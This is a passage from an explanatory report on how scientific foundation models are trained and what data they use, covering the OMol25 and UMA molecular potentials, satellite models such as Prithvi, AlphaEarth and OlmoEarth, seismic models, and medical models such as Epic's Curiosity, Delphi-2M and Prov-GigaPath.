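For years, the datasets for training potentials on molecules mostly covered neutral molecules of a few common elements, with 20 to 30 atoms on average. In autumn 2023, Brandon Wood and Larry Zitnick of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and Samuel Blau of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory set out to build a much broader one. They recruited colleagues from six universities, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the drug company Genentech. The team released Open Molecules 2025, or OMol25, on 14 May 2025, as Berkeley Lab's *Computational Chemistry Unlocked* (2025) recounts.

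*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of structures with 2 to 350 atoms, 50 on average, covering the first 83 elements. The dataset has more than 140 million calculations according to the current version of the paper, compared with more than 100 million in the announcement. Many structures carry an electric charge or unpaired electrons, which earlier datasets mostly left out. Removing an electron changes a structure's energy even if the atoms stay in place, so a network trained on OMol25 needs the total charge and the spin (a count of unpaired electrons) as additional inputs.

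The team had to invent or collect the structures before it could calculate anything, and it used at least 14 methods to do so. For proteins, it took structures from experiments, cut out the pocket around a bound drug or metal atom, added the missing hydrogens and simulated the fragment's motion with a classical model that needs little computing power. For metal complexes, a program attached random combinations of known molecular groups to a chosen metal. For batteries, the team simulated boxes of electrolyte and cut out the cluster of molecules around each ion. It then stretched or squeezed some clusters and changed others by adding or removing an electron.

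Roughly a quarter of OMol25 consists of older public collections, which the team recalculated with its own settings so that every label comes from one level of theory. The team also trained three preliminary potentials on about half of the new data and ran simulations with them. It then ran DFT calculations on snapshots from those simulations, partly to find where the models performed badly and needed more data.

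The team chose ωB97M-V because it is among the most accurate functionals, and the only ones that consistently beat it required too much computation. DFT programs calculate some terms by summing over a grid of points, and with ordinary grids the energies and forces disagreed slightly. The best potentials now have errors as small as this disagreement, so the team used a finer grid, which required more computation.

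The more than 140 million calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. That averages about 47 core-hours per calculation, or 44 minutes on a 64-core server. The rounder figures given at launch, six billion core-hours and 100 million calculations, average 60 core-hours each. Blau said that 1,000 typical laptops would need over 50 years to do the same work. At an assumed price of one US cent per core-hour, the 6.6 billion core-hours would cost $66 million.

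Meta ran nearly all the calculations on servers in its private cloud that would otherwise have been idle, for example when Facebook and Instagram users in one part of the world were asleep. It could reclaim a server for higher-priority work at any moment, so the software had to handle interrupted calculations. Few other organisations have that much idle hardware, so the method is hard to copy.

Other groups do not need to copy it, because the data, like ERA5, are public under a Creative Commons licence. Levine and colleagues also released a set of tests, a public leaderboard and trained models, whose licence permits commercial use but restricts some countries and purposes.

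Future datasets may be able to do more with fewer calculations. *Atoms that Matter* (2026) argues that the largest materials datasets are 99% redundant and that the local surroundings of atoms can be used to choose which 1% to keep. Random cuts do more harm. When Levine and colleagues trained a small model on a random 4 million of OMol25's structures, about 3% of the total, its error on molecules of new composition was 3.25 kcal/mol, compared with 2.15 when it was trained on the full set. The two results are compatible, since a carefully chosen 1% may hold more information than a random 3%. Also, the first result is for materials and the second for molecules.

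### Why datasets with different settings do not mix

Groups have published hundreds of millions of DFT calculations. Pooling them could provide more data with little extra computing, but it is difficult because DFT energies depend on the settings. OMol25 uses the ωB97M-V functional and the program ORCA. OMat24, Meta's dataset of inorganic materials, uses the PBE functional and the program VASP, which leaves out the inner electrons and measures energy from a different zero.

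For a single water molecule, calculations like those in OMol25 give a total energy of about −2,080 electronvolts (eV), while VASP gives about −14 eV. Both are correct on their own scales. A network trained on both labels for the same input minimizes squared error by predicting their average, −1,047 eV, which is off by more than 1,000 eV on either scale.

Most of the gap is a fixed amount per atom of each element, so developers can subtract it. Wood and colleagues calculate the energy of each isolated atom with each dataset's own settings and subtract it from the total. For water, this leaves about −10 eV on either scale, which is the energy change when the atoms bind. They then add the atoms' standard heats of formation, which are the same for every dataset.

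Subtraction cannot remove every difference between PBE and ωB97M-V, because they also give different forces and different binding energies, and the difference in binding energy varies with the bonds.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *ILMlip*, deal with this by training in two stages. At the Technical University of Ilmenau in Germany, they built small, fast potentials from three public collections, OMat24, MPtrj and sAlex, with 110.6 million training structures and 89 elements. MPtrj and sAlex use the same settings as the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, while OMat24 has its own.

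In the first stage, the network trains on all three collections. For OMat24's energies, training also fits an offset for each element. The offsets absorb the difference in zero point, so OMat24 does not shift the predicted energies away from the Materials Project scale. OMat24's forces remain useful because they depend on the slope of the energy, which adding a constant does not change. Hänseroth and Dreßler keep the version of the network that best predicts energies on the Materials Project scale.

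The second stage starts from that version, at a tenth of the learning rate, and uses only data that share one set of settings. One line of models continues training on MPtrj and sAlex, with each element's reference energy refitted first. The other continues on OMat24 and builds the learned offsets into its reference energies. The models thus benefit from the breadth of all the data, and the second stage corrects the disagreements that remain.

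Hänseroth and Dreßler tested the first line of models on Matbench Discovery, which measures how well a model identifies the stable crystals among about 250,000 hypothetical ones. The six model sizes scored from 0.75 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, against 0.935 for the leader in November 2026. The smallest has only 140,000 parameters.

They also measured how much pre-training helps someone who studies a single material. For each of six materials, they fine-tuned a small model on about 2,000 DFT snapshots, which cut its force error by a factor of 4 to 13. But the same network, trained from random parameters on the same snapshots, ended up with practically the same error (33.3 against 33.5 meV/Å). Better pre-training did help in the electrolyte study described earlier, but that study tested transfer to related materials. When 2,000 calculations on the exact material are available, pre-training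 may do little to improve the predicted forces.

### UMA and its linear experts

Hänseroth and Dreßler produce a separate model for each energy scale. Wood and colleagues wanted one model for all of them, so they trained UMA on five of Meta's datasets, with an input that specifies which dataset's settings to reproduce.

| Dataset | Contents | Structures | Average atoms | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
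| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 100.8 million | 19 | PBE |
| OMol25 (partial) | Molecules | 75.9 million | 52 | ωB97M-V |
| OC20, extended | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229.1 million | 77 | RPBE |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals | 24.9 million | 130 | PBE with a correction for weak attraction |
| ODAC25 | Porous materials for capturing CO₂ | 28.5 million | 178 | PBE with the same correction |

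The datasets contain 459 million structures in total. OMol25 was still unfinished when the first training runs began, but the released models trained on all of it. Because the datasets differ in size and in how much information they hold, the training program gives OMat24 and OMol25 four times the sampling weight of OC20.

One network that imitates five kinds of calculation needs a lot of capacity, and more parameters normally make every prediction slower. Simulations can take millions of steps, so speed matters. UMA gets around this with a mixture of linear experts. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of parameters W. UMA's layers have several such matrices, the experts, and blend their results:

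y = α₁(W₁x) + α₂(W₂x) + …

The weights α add up to 1. A small side network computes them from the elements present, the total charge, the spin and the chosen dataset. None of these change while the atoms move, so the weights stay the same for a whole simulation. Since each expert does nothing but multiply, the program can combine the matrices first:

W* = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …, and then y = W*x

Suppose two experts multiply their input by 2 and 6, and their weights in the blend are 0.75 and 0.25. For an input of 5, they give 10 and 30, which blend to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15. Merging the experts first gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, and 3 × 5 is also 15. The program merges them once, before the simulation starts, so every later step takes the same amount of computation as with a single expert.

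Language models also use experts, but usually pick a few for each token. If a potential switched experts as the atoms moved, the energy could jump, and the forces at the jump would be meaningless. UMA avoids this by using all its experts in fixed proportions.

The medium model, UMA-M, has 1.4 billion parameters, of which about 50 million are active after merging. The small one, UMA-S, has 150 million, of which 6 million are active, and simulates 1,000 atoms at 16 steps a second on one GPU. A small network trained on all five datasets was less accurate than separate networks for each, but adding experts made it about as accurate. Most of the gain came from the first eight experts, and going from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. Experts also help less as the networks grow.

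Wood and colleagues report that a single UMA model, without fine-tuning, matches or beats specialised models in many areas. In a test of finding where a molecule settles on a catalyst surface, UMA-M succeeded 72% of the time, against 61% for the best earlier model. The claim does not extend to Matbench Discovery, which uses the Materials Project's settings. A model can be told which settings to reproduce only if it was trained on them, and these are not among UMA's five, so the team fine-tuned the models on MPtrj and sAlex before that test.

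Meta updated the small model in March 2026. The update, UMA-S-1.2, has 64 experts and more data, including polymers, which OMol25 lacked. It also has a separate energy output for each dataset, whereas the original had one for all of them.

### What DFT labels cannot teach

A potential that reproduced its labels perfectly would still have all of DFT's errors. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) describes a model trained on one functional as a foundation model for that level of theory. Levine and colleagues report that their models are within about 1 kcal/mol, a common threshold for useful accuracy in chemistry, but this is relative to calculations with the ωB97M-V functional, and the difference from laboratory measurements can be larger.

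Hänseroth and Dreßler's potentials predict densities for molten alkali chlorides that are 11 to 18% too low. Part of the error comes from the OMat24 training data, which were computed with a version of PBE that omits dispersion, the weak attraction between all atoms. That version is known to underestimate the density of such liquids. Training on more OMat24 data would reproduce the same error more precisely. Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that data quality now limits universal potentials more than network design does.

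Better labels exist but take far more computation. Coupled-cluster theory, which treats the interactions between electrons much more fully, is the usual standard for small molecules. The computation needed for its common form, CCSD(T), grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies it by 128. Nobody could run it on 140 million structures of 50 atoms.

Developers therefore use a few accurate calculations to correct many faster, less accurate ones. In transfer learning, they pre-train on DFT and fine-tune on coupled-cluster data. Delta-learning instead trains the network on the difference between the two methods. This difference is smaller and smoother than the energy itself, so it takes fewer examples to learn, but users have to run the faster method for every prediction. *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained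 On?* (Dral, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which stacking several such corrections cut the computation needed for accurate reference data by 99%. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, within a single dataset, accurate energies combined with forces from a faster method can work nearly as well as accurate values for both.

Experimental measurements are the only training labels free of theoretical error. Developers can adjust a pre-trained potential until its simulations match a measured quantity, such as the infrared light that a substance absorbs. The adjusted potential then predicts that quantity better than the quantum method that produced its original training data. Dral and colleagues point out that suitable measurements are often missing, and that measurements have errors of their own.

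Dral and colleagues also dispute the common belief that only experiments can make a potential more accurate than its training data. Quantum chemists have long combined results from several methods to estimate what a better one would give. Dral and colleagues trained one network on four methods at two levels of numerical detail, for ammonia as it flips inside out like an umbrella, then applied a standard extrapolation formula to the network's predictions. The error against a more detailed reference was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data. The extrapolated predictions also gave a gap of 0.754 cm⁻¹ between two of ammonia's energy levels, closer to the experimental value of 0.793 than the 0.669 from a network imitating the best training method.

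Ammonia has four atoms, and the training data already included coupled-cluster results, so this was a favourable case. In the team's other main example, the network learned how the energy changes with one adjustable ingredient of the DFT functional. The team adjusted that ingredient to match two coupled-cluster energies for the molecule malonaldehyde. This reduced the error in the energy barrier for a hydrogen atom's jump within the molecule from 1.23 to 0.05 kcal/mol. But a good match was likely, because the two energies used for the adjustment define this barrier.

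The strategic roadmap proposes training better functionals with neural networks. If these functionals proved reliable across chemistry, they could label far more structures than coupled-cluster theory can, and more accurately than standard DFT does. The roadmap adds that any scheme for mixing methods would still need a trusted set of high-accuracy calculations as a reference, which the research community would have to build and maintain together.

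## How are models of the land surface and the ground beneath it trained?

Satellite images are free, like ERA5, because governments pay for the satellites and publish what they record. Companies pay for most measurements of the ground below and often keep them private.

### The satellite archives

The two main archives come from Landsat, a programme of NASA and the US Geological Survey that launched its first satellite in 1972, and from the Sentinel satellites of the EU's Copernicus programme. According to *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025), Landsat 8 and 9 together cover each place every eight days, and the two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the equator every five days. The Landsat pixels are mostly 30 metres wide, and the Sentinel-2 pixels are 10 to 60 metres wide.

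Each image has several spectral bands, which are ranges of wavelengths. A phone camera records three bands (red, green and blue), while Landsat and Sentinel-2 also record infrared light. Healthy leaves reflect much more near-infrared light than red light, so these bands help distinguish crops from bare soil. Sentinel-1 carries a radar, which sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so it works through cloud.

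### One training example

Each training example for Prithvi-EO-2.0, the second version of the model from NASA and IBM, shows one place on four dates in the six bands that both Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites record. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, took the images from a NASA archive that adjusts pictures from the two kinds of satellite to match one another on a 30 m grid. The dates are one to six months apart, so an example can show a crop growing or a forest losing its leaves.

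Each image measures 224 × 224 pixels, or about 6.7 km on each side. One example therefore contains

4 × 6 × 224 × 224 = 1,204,224 numbers

which is about a sixtieth of a global weather state at full resolution. One version of the model also receives the dates and the latitude and longitude. The training program leaves these out at random 10% of the time, so that the model can also handle images without them.

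### Masked training, step by step

For the larger Prithvi model, the program cuts each image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives 256 patches per date and 1,024 per example, each with 14 × 14 × 6 = 1,176 numbers. Each patch becomes one token, and the program adds numbers that encode its position and date.

The program then hides some tokens at random. If it hides three quarters, 256 remain. The encoder, the main part of the network, processes only these and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the patch in its context. The decoder receives the embeddings and a placeholder for each hidden patch, marked with the patch's position and date. It predicts the 1,176 numbers in each hidden patch. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixel values, and the program uses its gradient to update both the encoder and the decoder.

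To predict a field in July from the same field in March and its neighbours, the network needs information about how vegetation changes through the year. Developers want the encoder for that information, so after pre-training they discard the decoder, as *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) explains, and attach a small new output part for each task.

Predicting hidden patches of satellite data can be too easy, because a hidden patch often looks much like the same place a month later or in another band. Some developers therefore hide 90% of the input. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, instead trained its OlmoEarth models by hiding whole groups of bands and having the network predict them from other bands or other satellites (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, *OlmoEarth*, 2025).

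OlmoEarth also learns without predicting pixels. The program multiplies each hidden patch by a fixed matrix of random numbers, and the network has to pick out the right result from those of other patches in the same group of bands. An earlier method produced the targets with a second network that changed during training. When Herzog and colleagues tried it, training collapsed, meaning that the network produced nearly the same output for every input. On a test of recognising land use, the earlier method scored 68.4% and the fixed matrix 87.2%.

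### Three models

| | Prithvi-EO-2.0 | AlphaEarth Foundations | OlmoEarth (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | NASA and IBM | Google DeepMind | Ai2 |
| Input satellites | Landsat, Sentinel-2 | Landsat, Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 | Landsat, Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 |
| Pixel width | 30 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Training data | 4.2 million examples | 8.4 million image sequences | 285,288 places, one year each |
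| Parameters | 300 or 600 million | 480 million | 1.4 to 300 million |
| Pre-training | 21,000 or 58,000 GPU-hours | 28,700 TPU-hours | 1,149 to 5,240 GPU-hours |
| Released | Weights and code | Yearly embeddings | Weights, code and training data |

Szwarcman and colleagues trained their models on a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. Training the larger model took 240 GPUs about ten days and 400 passes through the data.

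AlphaEarth's training set is far larger, with 3.05 billion images that take up nearly 7 petabytes, including duplicate copies. Google trained the model for 56 hours on 512 TPUs, its own AI chips. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 256 sequences each, which is only about three passes through the data. Brown and colleagues also trained a model with about a billion parameters, but kept the smaller one because it is more efficient to run over the whole planet.

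AlphaEarth turns the images of a place over a period, usually a year, into 64 numbers, called an embedding, for every 10 m square. During training, the program removes one image per source from the input, and a decoder has to rebuild each one from the embedding, the date and the sensor's settings. The decoder also has to predict data that the encoder never receives, including tree heights measured by laser, ground elevation and monthly climate. A copy of the network gets only some of the satellite images, and the loss penalises any difference between its embeddings and those from the full set. This makes the embedding depend less on which satellites passed over.

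Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks with at most 300 labelled points per class, using simple classifiers. Errors were on average 24% lower than with the next-best method for each task. With a single label per class, the advantage shrank to 4%.

OlmoEarth's training data take up only about 10 terabytes, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Training ran for 667,200 steps of 512 examples each, or about 1,200 passes through the data, though each pass crops the images differently and hides different parts. Pre-training and fine-tuning all four sizes of the model used 4,307 kWh of electricity, about what an average US household uses in five months.

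### Releasing weights or releasing embeddings

A user who has a model's weights (the values of its parameters) can fine-tune the model, run it on satellite images from any date and check how it behaves. But the user has to collect and prepare the images and pay for the computing.

Embeddings remove most of that work. AlphaEarth's embeddings take up 64 bytes per 10 m square, so a year of them for France (about 550,000 km²) comes to some 350 GB. A researcher with a few hundred labelled points can fit a simple classifier to them without running a neural network. Source Cooperative, a data-sharing site, hosts the embeddings for 2017 to 2025.

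But users cannot fine-tune embeddings, and one summary per year cannot show when a flood arrived or a crop failed. Ai2's *OlmoEarth*, the announcement of the rival model, notes that Google has not released its own model. Only Google can therefore provide embeddings for shorter periods. Google Maps Platform's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations* offers them for periods as short as five days, in a private preview for organisations that sign up, with free samples for selected academics.

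Users can compute OlmoEarth embeddings for their own purposes with public code and weights, as Johnson, Bastani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing OlmoEarth embeddings*, and Ai2 has published yearly embeddings back to 2017. Ai2's *Introducing Vernier* describes a model that uses these embeddings to sharpen US weather forecasts from 3 km to 100 m, and reports that they were its most important input. Ai2's licence bars military and extractive industries from using OlmoEarth.

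Many groups release less than Ai2 does. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 152 papers on satellite models, 39% of which released no weights.

### Sensors and resolution

Using more sensors gives a model more information but makes it harder to run, because users then need data from the same sensors. Brown and colleagues used three satellite families as inputs and all other data only as training targets. Herzog and colleagues also use maps of crops, buildings and land cover only as training targets. Maps go out of date, so a model that relied on them would be of little use to the many users who want to detect change. Adding aerial photographs at 2.5 m resolution and ERA5 weather data did not significantly improve OlmoEarth.

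Satellite failures can also leave gaps in the data, as happened with radar coverage after Sentinel-1B stopped working in December 2021. AlphaEarth's training simulates such gaps by withholding all radar images, 30% of the time, from the copy of the network that receives reduced inputs.

Smaller pixels show more detail but need more computing. A one-hectare field covers about 11 pixels at 30 m and 100 at 10 m. How the bands are grouped also affects computing. The first OlmoEarth made three tokens from each Sentinel-2 patch, one for each of the satellite's pixel sizes. *OlmoEarth v1.2* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put all the bands into one token. At first this cut accuracy on the land-use test from about 94% to 84%, probably because the network no longer had to predict some bands from others. Blanking out random bands in the input restored most of the accuracy. With this and other changes,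 the 90-million-parameter Base model took a third as many GPU-hours to train.

### Sampling the globe

Szwarcman and colleagues picked map tiles by type of land cover, because a random sample of the Earth's surface would be mostly ocean, and a random sample of land would contain a lot of desert and ice and very few cities. They then added 1,000 tiles that together contain about 60% of the world's urban area. This also brought in too much farmland, because farms tend to surround cities. They reduced the share of open sea and desert, whose very dark or very bright pixels made training unstable.

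Brown and colleagues started from 1.2 million squares linked to a Wikipedia article or a record of a plant, animal or fungus. These squares cluster where people live, so the team added 3.9 million places from 846 ecological regions, aiming for the same number from each region regardless of its size. They left out Antarctica because it lacked radar images.

For OlmoEarth, Herzog and colleagues listed 120 kinds of feature in OpenStreetMap, from roads to geothermal power plants, and took up to 10,000 squares containing each. Volunteers make OpenStreetMap, so an unmapped village is less likely to enter the training set.

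None of the three teams sampled by country or income. The extra training targets favour the United States, because AlphaEarth's land-cover map and one of OlmoEarth's two crop maps cover only that country.

Clouds skew the sample too. Szwarcman and colleagues discarded any example with more than 20% cloudy pixels, which removes more images from the wet tropics than from dry regions. To limit the imbalance, they kept at most ten examples from any one spot. Brown and colleagues kept cloudy images as inputs but left the cloudy pixels out of the loss. The radar images help fill the gaps.

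### Pre-training against training from scratch

Herzog and colleagues fine-tuned the Base model twice for each task, once from its pre-trained parameters and once from random ones. For EuroSAT and the brick-kiln test, the table gives the percentage of images that the model classified correctly. For the other tasks, it gives overlap, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

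| Test | From random parameters | From pre-trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use) | 80.3 | 98.7 |
| Brick kilns | 94.7 | 98.6 |
| PASTIS (crop types in France) | 43.9 | 64.3 |
| MADOS (marine debris and oil spills) | 45.6 | 77.8 |
| Sen1Floods11 (floods) | 77.0 | 79.8 |

The pre-trained version scored higher than the randomly initialized one every time, by 2.8 to 32.2 points. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pre-training. Both versions followed the same fine-tuning recipe, which freezes the encoder for the first fifth of training. That suits a pre-trained encoder but wastes training time on a random one. A network of 90 million parameters is also large for datasets of a few thousand images, and a smaller one might do better when trained from scratch.

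Researchers who had not built OlmoEarth found a similar pattern in other satellite models. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, express the benefit as a share of what the pre-trained model achieves above chance:

gain = (pre-trained score − from-scratch score) / (pre-trained score − chance score)

Guessing scores about 10% on EuroSAT, which has ten classes, so the gain in Herzog and colleagues' test would be 18.4 / 88.7, or 21%. Turkoglu and colleagues found the largest gains on MADOS, which has few labelled images, and clear gains on four other tests, including PASTIS. Gains were small for floods and burn scars, two of the tasks Prithvi is best known for.

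They also measured how much fine-tuning changes a pre-trained network by comparing the main directions in each layer's parameters before and after. A score of 1 means no change. Models pre-trained and tested on ordinary photographs scored close to 1, while models pre-trained on satellite images averaged about 0.55. Pre-training still helped the satellite models, but fine-tuning changed much of what they had learned.

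Small differences between published scores mean little in this field. The audit that Lehmann and colleagues cite found 47 cases in which papers reported scores at least five points apart for the same model on the same test. Scaling the images differently can be enough to cause such a gap.

### Below the surface

A seismic survey is the underground counterpart of a satellite image. A ship or truck sends sound waves into the ground, and sensors record the echoes from boundaries between rock layers. Computers turn the echoes into a volume, a three-dimensional block of reflection strengths. Geologists slice it into sections and look for faults, bodies of salt, and layers that may hold oil or gas. A well gives direct measurements of the rock, but only along one narrow hole.

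Oil and gas companies commission many of these surveys and drill many of the wells, and state geological agencies hold other records. A good survey can show a competitor where to drill, so companies have a reason to keep it private. According to *The NCS-Model* (2026), most seismic models rely on limited or proprietary data.

Developers often use simulated surveys instead. A program generates layers of rock, folds and breaks them, and calculates the echoes they would produce. Because the program places every fault, the labels are exact and don't have to be drawn by hand. Real rock and recording noise vary more than simulated ones, so a network trained this way may do worse on real surveys.

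Norway is an exception to the secrecy. The NCS models, named after the Norwegian Continental Shelf, were pre-trained on surveys from the country's public DISKOS database, and the developers released the weights. Each model took about 250 GPU-hours, under 2% of what the smaller Prithvi model used. Many university groups could get that much computing time, but they would struggle to find the surveys without a database like Norway's.

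Other developers have assembled larger collections. One earlier model used 192 surveys from around the world, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (2026). In *SeisDFE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 5.34 million two-dimensional images cut from more than 500 volumes. Their model has 7 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the larger Prithvi.

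Guo and colleagues froze the encoder and trained small output parts for four tasks: classifying rock types by their seismic patterns, finding salt, finding faults and estimating the relative ages of layers. SeisDFE beat earlier seismic models on all four tasks, and beat a model pre-trained on ordinary photographs on all but finding faults. The largest gains came with few labels. On F3, a public survey from the Dutch North Sea, Guo and colleagues gave each model two labelled sections and had it label the whole volume. SeisDFE's overlap score was 12 to 19 points higher than the other models' scores.

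## How are medical models trained, and who holds the data?

Hospitals and health systems hold most medical data. These data have commercial value, but they describe patients, so privacy rules limit who can train on them.

### Turning a health record into tokens

Epic Systems, an American company, sells hospitals the software that stores their patient records. Its customers can pool copies of these records, with names and other identifiers removed, in a shared database called Cosmos. In August 2025, Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters, such as office visits and hospital stays, from 310 health systems.

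*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that researchers from Epic, Microsoft and Yale trained on part of Cosmos. The researchers kept only adults with at least two face-to-face encounters within two years, because people who get most of their care elsewhere have incomplete records. This left 118 million patients and 115 billion events since 2012. The models use only coded events, not doctors' notes or images.

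Suppose a 54-year-old woman sees an internist about fatigue and learns that she has type 2 diabetes. Her sequence begins with four tokens for her sex, race, age group and the five-year period in which her record starts. It then continues:

start of record · office visit begins · internal medicine · fatigue · E11 · 65 · HbA1c test · highest tenth · A10 · BA · 02 · office visit ends · 3–6 months pass

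E11.65 is the standard code for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, and the program splits it into the disease and the detail. A10BA02 is the code for the drug metformin. The codes for all diabetes drugs start with A10, so the network can learn from that token what the drugs have in common. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months. The program sorts the results of each test into ten equal groups, so HbA1c results of 8.5% and 9% may become the same token. The full vocabulary has 7,105 tokens.

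The network learns to predict each token from those before it. After "3–6 months pass", it might give a 70% probability to another office visit and 4% to an emergency visit. The loss is calculated the same way as for a hidden symbol in a molecule's text string. It is 0.36 if the woman went to an office and 3.2 if she went to an emergency department.

To forecast, the program picks the next token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the record, and repeats until the simulated timeline covers, say, two years. It generates many timelines this way. If 3 of 60 contain a stroke, the estimated two-year risk of stroke is 5%. The same timelines also give estimates for every other event in the vocabulary, so the model needs no fine-tuning for a new question.

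### How well Epic's models predict

Waxler and colleagues tested three models, the largest with a billion parameters, on 78 tasks. They also trained specialised models for each task on up to 5 million patient histories. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the predicted event than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

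The largest model matched or beat the specialised models on most tasks, and accuracy rose with model size. It scored 0.770 at predicting which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. For patients on cholesterol treatment, however, it was worse at predicting every diagnosis tested, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.

The model also had a lower AUC on five of six tests of predicting a disease the patient had never had. The simulations may partly explain this. With 60 simulated timelines per patient, the smallest risk above zero that the model can estimate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each of these diseases. On a measure that puts more weight on finding rare cases, the model scored higher on all six tests.

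The test patients were a random tenth of the same database, so these results do not show how the models would perform in health systems outside Cosmos. The team also did not check accuracy separately for different groups of patients.

Epic now calls the models Curiosity. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), 20 healthcare organisations were validating Curiosity in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. Yale researchers tested it on 3,000 patients sent home from emergency departments after treatment for abdominal pain. It was better than a conventional model at predicting which patients would return and need admission. The test was not fully independent, because Yale researchers also helped to develop the models.

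### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M uses much less information about each person. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a study that recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. The model has 2.2 million parameters, which is about the best size for a dataset this small.

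Each person's sequence lists diseases by age at first diagnosis, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, but no test results or drugs. Every token has an exact age, such as (high blood pressure, 51.2 years), instead of the position numbers that language models use. Young people can go decades without a diagnosis, so the program adds "no event" tokens, on average one every five years, to give the model points at which to update its predictions.

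After each token, the model outputs a daily rate λ for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The probability that disease j comes next is its share of the total:

P(j comes next) = λⱼ / (sum of all rates)

If the rate for diabetes is 0.00008 a day and the rates for all events add up to 0.0005, the chance that diabetes comes next is 0.00008 / 0.0005 = 16%. The average wait until the next event of any kind is 1 / 0.0005 = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The chance of diabetes within a year is 1 − e^(−0.00008 × 365.25) = 2.9%. One part of the training loss depends on which event came next and another on how long it took, so the model learns rates that fit both.

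Delphi-2M predicted the next diagnosis with an average AUC of about 0.76 in participants left out of training, which fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It was about as accurate as the scores doctors use for heart disease and dementia, but a single HbA1c measurement predicted diabetes better than the model did.

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, unchanged, to Danish health registries covering 1.93 million people. They used records up to a cut-off date, skipped a year and predicted diagnoses in the following year. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the same kind of test in UK Biobank. The Danish registries have no data on smoking, drinking or body mass, so the model had less information there. Most of what it learned therefore holds in another country's health system, though Denmark, like the UK, is a rich northern European country with public healthcare.

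The model's forecasts for individuals are still rough. When the team simulated lives from age 60, about 17% of the diagnoses predicted for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based on age and sex alone.

### Pathology slides: tiles first, then the whole slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue. A scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process as a single image. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) describes Prov-GigaPath, a model that Microsoft researchers and their partners trained in two self-supervised stages to handle this. They used 171,189 slides from more than 30,000 patients of Providence, a large American health network with 28 cancer centres.

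The program cuts each slide into tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. The whole collection gives 1.38 billion tiles, an average of about 8,100 per slide. The largest slide has 70,121 tiles, or about 4.6 billion pixels.

In the first stage, a network called the tile encoder learns from single tiles. It learns to give matching outputs for several altered copies of the same tile, such as cropped or recoloured ones. This teaches it to respond to the shapes of cells and tissue more than to staining or framing. The encoder then turns every tile into an embedding, so a slide becomes a sequence of up to 70,121 tokens.

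In the second stage, a slide encoder learns from these sequences by rebuilding hidden tile embeddings from the rest, much as Prithvi rebuilds hidden patches of a satellite image. The encoder compares nearby tiles in detail and samples distant ones more and more sparsely, because comparing every tile with every other, as an ordinary transformer does, would mean 4.9 billion pairs for the largest slide.

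Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Prov-GigaPath for 26 tasks, and it beat three earlier public models on 25 of them, 18 by a significant margin. It also outperformed them on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the main public collection, with about 30,000 slides, even though earlier models had trained on TCGA and Prov-GigaPath had not.

When the team replaced the pre-trained slide encoder with a randomly initialised one, the average AUC for identifying cancer subtypes fell only from 0.903 to 0.886. The model's average AUC for predicting mutations in five lung cancer genes from the appearance of the tissue was 0.626, the best of any model tested but too low to replace a genetic test.

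Xu and colleagues then trained the model further to match each slide to the pathologist's report that comes with it. This let users sort slides by typing the names of cancer subtypes, without giving the model any labelled slides.

Models increasingly handle pathology slides alongside other medical data. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google model whose training data include whole slides and three-dimensional CT and MRI scans.

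### Adding medicine to a general-purpose model

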